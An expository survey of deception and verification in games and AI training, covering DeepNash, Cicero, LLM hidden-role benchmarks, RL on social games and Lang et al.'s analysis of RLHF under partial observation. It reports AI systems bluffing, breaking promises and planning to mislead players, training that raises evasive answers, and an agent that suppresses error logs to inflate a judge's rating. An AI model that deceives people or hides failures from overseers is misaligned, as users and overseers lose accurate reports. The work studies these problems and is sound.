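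Players can also hide their plans when the whole board is visible. In chess this matters little to a player who can calculate perfectly, since a best move is safe whatever the opponent plans. It matters more when players could benefit from trusting each other. In the earlier game, a point that Ann hands to Bob grows to four. If Bob promises to return two, Ann will see what he does, but she does not know whether he means to keep his promise. If she knew his payoffs and that he cared about nothing else, she would ignore the promise. It can deceive her only if she is unsure what he wants or fails to think it through.

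### DeepNash's bluffs

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, learned to bluff through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes three examples from games against people. In Stratego, higher-numbered pieces capture lower ones. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the weak Spy can capture it by attacking first.

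Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues describe a game in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022) in which DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout, a 2, to chase the opponent's 8. DeepNash had already lost its only 9, so only its 10 could have chased an 8 safely. The human player therefore tried to ambush the piece with the Spy, and lost the Spy to the Scout.

In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent took for a bluff, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In a third, DeepNash moved a Scout towards the opponent's 10, as a player might move a Spy. This let DeepNash's 7 capture a 5 a few moves later, before the 5 could take the Scout and reveal that it was not the Spy.

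DeepNash also passed up a capture, apparently to keep information hidden. It could have taken a 6 with its 9, but it gave this move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think it was probably hiding the identity of the 9. In another position, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, while the opponent still had all its 7s and 8s. The opponent had revealed many of its strongest pieces, however, and DeepNash had revealed almost none. Because of this, DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it went on to win.

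DeepNash was trained to find an equilibrium policy. No one programmed it to mislead people, and it has no explicit model of what its opponent believes. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way.

The lack of an explicit model does not settle whether DeepNash deceives in the behavioural sense. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether DeepNash would still chase the 8 with its Scout if this had no effect on the opponent's moves. The three games do not show this. They also do not show how often DeepNash bluffs, because Perolat and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

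### How Cicero connected messages to moves

Unlike DeepNash, Cicero, Meta's program for the full game of Diplomacy, had to talk. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team connected Cicero's messages to its planned moves.

They started with a language model and trained it on almost 13 million messages from about 40,000 games between people. Each training message came with an "intent", a set of orders that the sender and recipient seemed likely to give if they said nothing more after it. Since the game records did not contain intents, a second model inferred them from the conversation.

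People often lie in Diplomacy, so their messages can be poor predictors of their orders. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave each turn a "lie score", based on how likely someone was to begin the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They left out the 5% of turns with the highest scores when they trained the model that inferred intents.

During a game, Cicero produced a message in three steps.

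1. A planning program chose one set of orders for Cicero and predicted what the other players would do. It settled on a single set to avoid inconsistency between what Cicero said and what it did.
2. The program picked orders for the recipient. It considered orders that the recipient might plausibly give and that a person might plausibly suggest at that point, and chose the ones that would help Cicero most.
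3. The language model wrote a message to fit both sets of orders. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, hostile, inconsistent with the plan or strategically unwise. One group of 16 filters rejected 53% of candidate messages during tournament games.

Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, suggested that Cicero never betrayed anyone intentionally, although it sometimes changed its plans.

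### Was Cicero honest?

In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Park and colleagues disputed Meta's account using records of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea, then promised to support England there if anyone attacked. Once England trusted this promise, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. Park and colleagues argued that Cicero could not have just changed plans, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before promising England support.

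In another case, Cicero stopped responding because of a technical problem. When a player asked where it had been, it gave an excuse involving a girlfriend.

Meta's safeguard did not rule out either case. It matched each message to Cicero's plan at the time of writing, but Cicero could revise its plan after any message. Every message to England and Germany might therefore have matched the plan when it was written, even though the conversation as a whole misled England. The safeguard did not cover the excuse about a girlfriend, because intents describe orders on the board and not facts about the speaker.

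The sequence of messages in the North Sea case is hard to explain as a series of innocent changes of plan. Even if it was one, Cicero had access to its earlier promise to England and did not tell England that the plan had changed before England had to write its orders. A stricter honesty rule would require a player to tell others when it abandons a plan that they are relying on.

That rule would have a drawback, because honest messages reveal information that a skilled player would withhold, just as Bob's bets reveal too much to Ann if he never bluffs. Meta's researchers acknowledged that writing messages to match Cicero's real plans could warn a player whom it was about to attack. They also did not tell players in the league games that one of their opponents was an AI, partly because they expected people to treat it differently if they knew.

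### Measuring lies and broken promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew they would face a bot. Before each round of negotiation, they recorded the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be lies. Cicero won 20 of the games.

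The researchers used a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the final orders. They counted a message as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
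| Human to human | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | Not measured | 8.6% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments. Their suspicions were a poor guide to actual lies. They flagged 162 messages from other people, but the senders had marked only five of these as lies.

People marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%). The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero because they did not expect it to hold a grudge.

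Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero, but the evidence for this is limited. When their program reported a broken commitment, it was right only 51% of the time, and it missed 29% of the real cases. If its error rates differed between humans and Cicero, the measured gap in deception could be misleading. The program also could not detect a false promise of a general alliance, which may matter more than a promise about a single move. Cicero did not mark its own lies, so the number of lies that people admitted cannot be compared with a similar figure for Cicero.

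Talking seems to have contributed little to Cicero's success. Researchers ran 180 games played only by copies of Cicero, varying whether and how the copies could communicate. The most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. So even if Cicero misled people, that may not be why it won. However, these games don't measure how much talking helps against humans, who respond to messages differently from copies of Cicero.

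### Language models in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games, some players have a secret identity that they must lie to protect. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) compares language models using one such game, Blood on the Clocktower. Evil players know who their teammates are, while good players do not know whom to trust. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the leading evil player, the Demon, secretly kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time. Most players also have special powers, many of which provide information.

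Patel ran 386 games in which one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On the Elo scale, this gap corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-430/400}} \approx 92\%.$$

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Its Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who receives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power did not depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team executed this teammate, and a good player who could identify executed players then confirmed that he had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player at the table, and the evil team won.

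The Demon's accusation was true, and so was the good player's confirmation. The Demon lied only about its role, and the true evidence made that lie believable. A reviewer who checked each accusation separately would have found this one correct.

In another game, one good player was the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose immediately. The good team, played by Claude Opus 4.6, had correctly identified the Demon. One evil player, played by Claude Opus 5.5, would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died. This player called for the Demon's execution and proposed that if the game continued afterwards, the group should execute the Saint next. The Saint agreed. In its private reasoning, the evil player had noted that the others "wouldn't have any way to know" that a new Demon had taken over.

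This reasoning is more direct evidence of intention than anything in DeepNash's games. The model described the false belief it expected the others to have and then relied on that belief when it acted.

### What the ratings measure

A team can improve its rating by getting better at lying or at catching liars. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, summarises Patel's results as showing that OpenAI's models did better than Anthropic's mainly on the good team, where they were more sceptical of isolated evidence. On the evil team, the two companies' models were almost level. The 430-point gap therefore should not be read as a measure of how much better GPT-6 Astra lies.

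Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, reports win rates for each side. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same overall ratings, 1,747 and 1,743. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and only 58% as evil. The figures come from 34 and 26 matches, which are small samples, but they suggest that two models with the same rating can differ considerably in how well they deceive.

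Foaster.ai ran a similar test with the game Werewolf. According to The Decoder, each game had two werewolves and four villagers, and every pair of models played ten games per role. GPT-5 came first. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* cautions that the test included only models that already played reasonably well, so a low rank does not mean a model plays badly. Ten games also give only a rough estimate of a model's win rate. If a model wins seven, the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

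In Patel's tournament, each team consisted of copies of one model. Copies may find it easier to follow each other's schemes, as copies of each separately trained Hanabi program did with their private conventions. The results may therefore overstate how well a model would conspire with different models. The tournament also did not test how well a model would deceive people, since no humans took part.

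### A game skill or a wider capacity?

One view is that these models are just playing the game well. The rules require evil players to lie, and everyone at the table knows some of the others are lying. A model that refused to lie would be playing badly, and the models that lie on the evil team try to find the truth when they are on the good team. On this view, a convincing Demon is no more worrying than a good actor or a poker player who bluffs at the right frequency.

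The opposing view is that the skills involved are useful outside Blood on the Clocktower. To win as evil, a model has to keep a false story consistent over several days, work out what each player knows, prepare for evidence that has not yet appeared and coordinate in secret. An AI agent that wanted to hide a mistake from its overseer, or to work with other agents against instructions, would need many of the same skills.

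These views answer different questions. The games show what a model can do when its role calls for deception, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would deceive anyone without being asked. On ability, the second view is more convincing for language models than for DeepNash, because DeepNash's bluffs are Stratego moves that cannot be used anywhere else, while a language model uses the same language and reasoning in a game as in other tasks.

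Even so, success in the game does not guarantee success elsewhere. Clocktower players have no outside records to consult, and the game ends before a lie has to hold up for long. A company can check an agent's story against files, logs and other people's reports. It may also be able to read the agent's private messages and reasoning, as Patel could when he traced the two schemes. An overseer who reads only an agent's final report has the same disadvantage as the good players, who saw only what others chose to show them.

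Developers may want to train models on social games because it is easy to check who won, but a model rewarded for lying as the Demon might also learn to lie in other situations. It might equally learn that lying is appropriate only when the rules call for it. Researchers could find out by testing a model before and after such training, using tasks where it has a secret and a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so.

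## Verifying moves, results and claims

Someone verifying a game may want to check that a move was good, that a player earned a result, or that a statement was true. Knowing who won is not enough to check all three.

In chess, the board and the list of moves are enough to verify moves, results and claims. An engine can evaluate each move, the moves alone determine the result, and anyone can test a claim like "your rook is pinned" by looking at the board. Suppose instead that Bob bets in three-card poker, tells Ann that he holds the 3, and wins a chip when she folds. Under the rules, the chip is his, but that doesn't show whether betting was wise, whether he would win in the long run, or whether he had the 3.

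### Judging a move

A chess engine can evaluate a move from the position and a few details such as castling rights. It does not need to know who is playing or what they would have done in another position. Sometimes the evaluation can be a proof. A proof that White wins from a position only has to list one White move for each situation that can arise, covering every Black reply. Schmid describes an optimal policy of this kind as a small certificate, which anyone can check in time proportional to its length, without searching the rest of the game. But most engine evaluations are estimates and can be badly wrong, as KataGo's were about rings of stones in Go.

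In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out in their paper on the two-player program Libratus. Even a bet with the best possible hand earns less if the player never bluffs. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that their six-player program Pluribus deals with this by first calculating what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then playing the action for the hand it has. To judge how Pluribus played two aces, a reviewer also needs to know what it would have done with the other hands.

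The Libratus team measured what can go wrong when a program considers part of a poker game in isolation. They used small versions of poker in which they could calculate exploitability exactly, and had the program recompute its policy when it reached the last betting round. One method assumed that the opponent had followed a fixed policy up to that point. This worked very well in one game, but in another it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable as it was without recomputation. A method that made the new policy fit with the rest of the game cut exploitability by more than three quarters in every case.

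Some poker decisions can be judged on their own. Folding a 3 in three-card poker is a mistake whatever else the player does, and in two-player hold'em a player should immediately fold a 2 and a 7 of different suits. For most other decisions, a reviewer needs to check the player's whole policy. This is easier with a program than with a person, because the reviewer can replay the same situation with different private cards and record what the program does.

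### What folded cards hide

Players usually show their cards only if someone calls, so the visible results are a biased sample. In the three-card equilibrium described earlier, Ann always passes first, and Bob then bets with every 3 and a third of his 1s. A quarter of his bets are therefore bluffs. But Ann calls two-thirds of the bluffs and only a sixth of the bets with a 3, because when Bob has the 3 she can only have a 1, which she folds, or a 2, which she usually folds. Among the bets she calls, the proportion of bluffs is

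$$\frac{\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} + 1 \times \frac{1}{6}} = \frac{4}{7}.$$

A spectator who counted only the cards shown would conclude that Bob bluffs with 57% of his bets, when the true figure is 25%. The spectator could correct this error with a record that included the folded cards, but not by watching more hands. A company that audits an AI agent's reports only when a customer complains has a similar problem.

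### How luck hides skill

Even with every card on record, a short match says little about who played better. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, simulated a million hands of no-limit hold'em between copies of the same program and found that the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Professionals consider an average win of 0.05 big blinds a hand sizable. For an edge of that size to stand out from zero with 95% confidence, a match would need about

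$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 13}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 260{,}000$$

hands. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 0.09 big blinds a hand, which is a huge margin in poker. Yet after 80,000 hands and seven days of play, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Dealing the same cards twice reduces the effect of luck. The organisers of the Claudico match, and of a later one with Libratus, paired the human players and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. The program held one side's cards in one room and the other side's cards in the other, so a deal that favoured it in one room favoured its opponent in the other. According to Schmid, this brings only a modest improvement.

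### AIVAT, worked through by hand

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, removes much more of the luck. It corrects the score for each random event whose probabilities are known. If $u(a)$ is the estimated value of the situation after outcome $a$, and $a_O$ is the outcome that occurred, the correction in its simplest form is

$$\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)] - u(a_O).$$

AIVAT lowers the score after lucky events and raises it after unlucky ones. These random events include the program's own choices, since a well-timed bluff can be as lucky as a good card. AIVAT also averages over all the hands the program might have held, given how it acted, instead of using only its actual hand.

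Three-card poker is small enough to do this exactly. Suppose Bob is the program under evaluation and both players follow the equilibrium above. Ann has a 2 and passes, and Bob bets. He wins one chip if she folds, wins two if she calls and he has the 3, and loses two if she calls and he has the 1.

1. Average over Bob's possible cards. Given his bet, he has the 3 with probability 3/4 and the 1 with probability 1/4. If Ann calls, his average result is $\frac{3}{4} \times 2 - \frac{1}{4} \times 2 = 1$. If she folds, he wins 1 with either card. The score is therefore 1 whatever she does.
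2. Correct for Bob's random choice. When Ann has a 2, Bob bets two-thirds of the time, which is worth 1. He passes the other third, always with the 1, and loses a chip. Before he chose, the situation was worth $\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$, so the correction is $\frac{1}{3} - 1 = -\frac{2}{3}$.
3. Correct for Ann's card. Bob expects 1/3 of a chip when she has a 2, but only 1/18 before the deal. The correction is $\frac{1}{18} - \frac{1}{3} = -\frac{5}{18}$.

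The final score is $1 - \frac{2}{3} - \frac{5}{18} = \frac{1}{18}$, which is Bob's long-run average. Every other hand these two policies can produce also scores $\frac{1}{18}$, so a single hand is enough to measure how well Bob does. The score still includes the full effect of any mistake Ann makes. If she folded a 3 to one of his bluffs, she would lose one chip instead of winning two, and the hand would score $3\frac{1}{18}$.

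In a real game the values $u$ are only estimates. Burch and colleagues prove that this does not bias the result, because the corrections average to zero for any fixed choice of $u$. A player therefore can't look better by adapting its play to the scoring method. Poor estimates remove less of the noise, but even with rough estimates, AIVAT cut the standard deviation in no-limit hold'em by more than two-thirds, which reduces the number of hands needed by about a factor of ten.

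### The big poker matches

The table gives the number of hands and the average win, in big blinds per hand, for the best-known no-limit hold'em matches between programs and professionals.

| Match | Hands | Program's average win | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −0.09 | Borderline significance |
| DeepStack, 2016, chips won | 44,852 | 0.492 | 95% interval of ±0.220 |
| DeepStack, 2016, with AIVAT | The same 44,852 | 0.486 | 95% interval of ±0.040 |
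| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | 0.147 | p = 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus and five humans, with AIVAT | 10,000 | 0.048 | Standard error of 0.025 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one human, with AIVAT | 10,000 | 0.032 | Standard error of 0.015 |

Without AIVAT, narrowing DeepStack's interval this much would have taken about 30 times as many hands. The method also let Moravčík and colleagues assess opponents individually. They found that DeepStack was ahead of all 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

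Pluribus is the most striking case because it lost chips overall in its match against five humans at a time. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, cite it as a case where AIVAT showed that a program was superhuman despite a losing result. The evidence from that match is not overwhelming, because the Pluribus team's one-sided test gave p = 0.028 and a two-sided 95% interval would just include zero. The match with five copies of Pluribus adds some support.

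Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody chose the values $u$ after seeing the hands. They fitted the values to 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match and made every player appear to win about 2 big blinds a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other fitted values, they got results that seemed to show, with extremely high statistical significance, that each player had both won and lost. They recommend fixing the value function before looking at the data.

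The method needs the probability of every chance event it corrects for, the program's policy, and the opponents' cards, including those they folded. Nobody knew the human players' policies, so the Pluribus team could not correct for the humans' choices in the same way and could not say which of them had played well. Outside games, even the chance probabilities are usually unknown. If an AI system makes money on the stock market for three months, there are no known odds from which to calculate how lucky it was.

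### Claims nobody can check

Cheap talk consists of messages that the receiver cannot check and that do not directly affect the sender's payoff. A Diplomacy player's promise of support is cheap talk, and so is a Clocktower player's claim to be the Investigator. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still be informative if the players' interests are close enough.

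In a standard example of their model, Bob knows the quality $q$ of his goods, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. He sends Ann a message, and she decides how much to order. She wants her order to equal $q$, while Bob wants it to equal $q + 0.1$, and each loses the square of the order's distance from their ideal. If Ann took exact reports at face value, Bob would add 0.1 to each. But she can believe a vaguer message. Suppose Bob says "low" when $q$ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and Ann orders 0.15 or 0.65, the average quality in each case. At $q = 0.3$ Bob would like an order of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he has no reason to misreport whether $q$ is above or below 0.3. The larger the gap between their ideal orders, the less Bob can credibly say. Once the gap reaches 0.25, his messages carry no information.

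### Proof and the meaning of silence

Things change if Bob can prove what he says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller who can prove a product's quality may end up revealing it even when it is bad.

Suppose quality is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and Ann pays a price equal to the quality she expects. Bob knows the quality and has a certificate that nobody can forge. He can show it or say nothing.

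| Sellers who show the certificate | What Ann pays a silent seller | Who would gain by also showing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Quality 3 |
| Quality 3 | 1.5 | Quality 2 |
| Qualities 2 and 3 | 1 | Nobody |

If every seller stayed silent, Ann would pay the average of 2, so a seller with quality 3 would do better to show the certificate. Silence would then mean a quality of 1 or 2, so a seller with quality 2 would also do better to show it. In the end only sellers with quality 1 stay silent, and Ann knows it. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't happen with cheap talk, because every seller would say "3" and Ann would still pay 2.

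Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- Proof is free. If the certificate costs 0.6, a seller with quality 2 would keep only 1.4 by showing it, less than the 1.5 that silence earns once the best sellers have come forward. Qualities 1 and 2 then stay hidden together.
- Ann knows that Bob has proof. If half of all sellers have no certificate, silence may be innocent. When everyone with a certificate for 2 or 3 shows it, a silent seller's goods are worth 1.75 on average, so a seller who is hiding a 1 gets 1.75.
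- Ann draws the right conclusion from silence. A trusting buyer who keeps paying 2 leaves the worst seller better off.
- Ann knows which way Bob wants to mislead her. Sellers always want to seem better. A poker player wants a weak card to look strong and a strong card to look weak, so keeping it covered says nothing about it.
- The proof covers everything that matters. If Bob can run ten tests and show only the best one, a genuine certificate may still mislead. A rival with access to the other nine could expose this, which is part of the appeal of having AI systems debate each other.

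The assumption that Ann knows what Bob could prove is especially relevant to AI agents. If a coding agent submits a change without test results, a reviewer who knows that it ran the tests can suspect that they failed, but one who does not know whether it ran them can conclude much less. An automatic record of which tests the agent ran, even one without results, would therefore let reviewers infer more from the agent's silence.

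### Hidden now, checkable later

A player may need to keep a fact secret during the game but prove it afterwards. Cryptographers do this with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a message $m$, Bob picks a long random string $r$ and publishes

$$c = H(m, r),$$

where $H$ is a hash function: it is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover its input or to find two inputs with the same output. Ann cannot read $m$ from $c$. Without the random string she could, if $m$ were a playing card, simply hash all 52 possibilities and see which one matched. When Bob later reveals $m$ and $r$, Ann computes the hash herself, and if it equals $c$ she knows that he has not changed his message. With a commitment in place of a hand over the coin, Ann and Bob could play matching pennies by telephone.

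Dealing cards by telephone is harder, because neither player may see the other's hand and there is no trusted dealer. Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman solved this problem in 1979 and called it "mental poker". Each player has a secret key $k$ and encrypts a card $x$ as $x^k \bmod p$, where $p$ is a large prime that both know. If both players encrypt a card, the two layers can be removed in either order, since $(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a$. The deal then goes as follows.

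1. Bob encrypts all 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to Ann.
2. Ann picks Bob's hand at random and sends it back. He decrypts it, and she learns nothing about it.
3. Ann picks her own hand, adds a layer with her key and sends it to Bob. He removes his layer without being able to read the cards, and she removes hers.
4. After the game, both reveal their keys, so each can check that the deck was complete and that the other played the cards they really held.

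Richard Lipton noticed that the original encryption preserves a mathematical property that only some numbers have, so a player could learn something about the hidden cards. Later schemes fixed this flaw.

Mental poker shows that players can enforce the rules of a hidden-information game without anyone seeing all the cards during play. But revealing the keys exposes folded hands, and therefore how each player bluffs. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid this by letting a player prove that they followed the rules without showing the cards.

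A commitment shows that a message has not changed, but it doesn't show that the message was true. For example, if a company publishes a hash of an AI agent's activity log every hour, an auditor can later confirm that nobody edited the log after each hash was published. The auditor can't confirm that the log recorded everything the agent did.

### Winning as a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks where a fixed rule decides success, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used the results of hidden-role games as the reward, aiming to teach social skills without another language model as judge. Such judges are noisy, and a model in training can learn to exploit them.

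They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on three hidden-role games: Werewolves, Undercover (some players have a slightly different secret word from the rest) and Insider (one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess). They used three others, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, only for testing. In each game, a majority tries to identify one or two hidden players.

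The model first learned to imitate stronger models' turns from 292 games those models had won. In the reinforcement learning stage, it played one seat alongside frozen copies of itself, against a team played by the larger model Gemma-3-27B. Its reward depended on whether its side won, with a penalty for replies the game software could not read. For each update, the researchers had the model play 36 deals eight times each. They compared the eight results on each deal with one another, which removes much of the luck of the deal, as mirrored cards do in poker. If the model wins six of the eight games on a deal, each win counts for about +0.58 and each loss for about −1.73.

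Every turn in a game receives the same score. If the model wins, a false accusation it made along the way earns as much credit as a correct deduction.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B beat Gemma-3-27B when it controlled a whole team.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
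| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Repeat of the main run, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of ten lighter runs, 240 updates | 75.0% | 45.8% |

The improvement on the trained games is large and appeared in every run. The 54.4% on held-out games is less certain, because He and colleagues chose to report the main run at the point where it did best on those games. A repeat of the run ended with a score slightly below that of the imitation stage. The ten lighter runs, which they did not select this way, suggest a typical gain of about six percentage points.

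In early experiments for the 2026 paper *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarding models only for winning gave a sparse and unstable training signal. The researchers instead rewarded models for behaviour such as identifying hidden roles correctly or getting the group to make the decision the model intended. The game software can check a guess about roles against the truth, but a reward for influence reinforces a persuasive lie as readily as a good argument.

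### What the model learned to say

A win in these games verifies that the model's side met the victory condition. It does not show that the model was honest.

He and colleagues gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, every player's role and had it label the speeches. Between the imitation stage and 240 updates, the share of hidden players' speeches that stated a known falsehood about the game fell from 13% to 7%, while the share that accused someone the speaker knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. In one game of Resistance, a spy said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." The other players can check a false claim about an earlier vote against the record, but they can't use the record to refute a suspicion.

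The new ways of deceiving worked mainly on the training opponent. After 180 updates, the hidden side's win rate against Gemma-3-27B rose from 51.9% to 74.4%, but it stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not trained against. The majority side improved against both opponents. Its players shared more of what they knew and coordinated their votes, so training with the same reward also produced some useful cooperation.

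The researchers then tested the model outside the games, in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. The 240 updates reduced outright lies from 47% of conversations at the imitation stage to 31%, but evasive or partly false answers rose from 27% to 45%. The proportion of truthful answers did not change significantly, so counting only provable lies would have made the model seem more honest than before.

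Penalizing false statements would only partly help. The game software has a record of every role, so it could catch a player who lies about being the Seer, the role that can learn other players' identities. It could not easily score a remark that someone seems suspicious, so the penalty would give a model even more reason to rely on such remarks.

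## Rewards from a judge who sees only part

The rules of a game score what really happened. A chess program can't win by making a lost position look won, and if a poker hand ends with both players showing their cards, the player with the better hand wins the chips. A person who rates an AI assistant's work can only score how the work looks to them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, relies on such ratings. People compare pairs of outputs, a program infers a reward that would explain their choices, and training then adjusts the model to maximize that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI agent learns from this process when the people comparing outputs cannot see everything it did.

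### A judge who sees everything

Let $s$ be the complete record of one attempt at a task, and let $G(s)$ be its return, the total reward it deserves by the judge's own standards. In the usual model, a judge who compares attempts $s$ and $s'$ prefers $s$ with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G(s) - G(s'))}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable judge. With $\beta = 1$, the judge prefers an attempt worth one point more about 73% of the time.

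The calculation also works in reverse, so a program that observes a 73% preference can infer a one-point difference. With enough comparisons, it can work out every return up to a constant, and adding the same constant to every return does not change which policy is best. So even a judge who often makes mistakes can teach the right policy, if they see the whole record and their mistakes follow the formula.

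### A judge who sees a log file

Now suppose the judge sees only part of the record, $O(s)$, such as a log file. They have to guess the rest, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability they give to each full record $s'$ that might lie behind the log. If the training program treats their choices as if they had seen everything, it learns the observed return

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

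Training then maximises a policy's average observed return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of its average true return, $J(\pi)$.

When an attempt looks better than it is, the gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ is its overestimation error. When it looks worse than it is, the gap is its underestimation error. If $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ are a policy's averages of these errors, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

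Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways of going wrong, both measured against the truly best policy.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the best policy and a higher observed return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the best policy and a lower true return.

An overjustifying agent gives the judge accurate information but gives up too much to provide it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who uses all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser to explain last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. Neither definition depends on what the agent believes or intends, so both are looser than the behavioural definition of deception used for games.

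Their main theorem says that if RLHF teaches a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the judge, then the learned policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ the learned one. The learned policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return, so the gap between the two returns must be larger for it:

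$$\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}}) > \bar{E}^+(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi^*).$$

This is possible only if $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. The first, combined with its higher observed return, is deceptive inflation. The second, combined with its lower true return, is overjustification.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that the program has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest observed return. Hidden information may do no harm if the best policy also looks best to the judge, so the theorem does not imply that RLHF must fail whenever something is hidden.

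### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's leading example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The judge sees only the log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it, which is a simple form of tampering with what the judge observes. Suppose hiding a failure loses 1 more point, because the judge would disapprove, and the CUDA installation works half the time.

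If only the drivers appear in the log, either the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, which is worth −5. A judge who thinks these equally likely scores the log at −2. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and the judge scores it at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the judge's score by 2 points but lowers the true value by 1.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | How it looks to the judge |
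|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |

RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors, which is deceptive inflation. If $r$ is the extra penalty for a hidden failure, suppression looks best to the judge whenever the judge thinks the probability that a drivers-only log hides a failure is below $5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$ this threshold is 83%, so a judge who was 80% sure that the agent had hidden a failure would still reward it for doing so. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated judges, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

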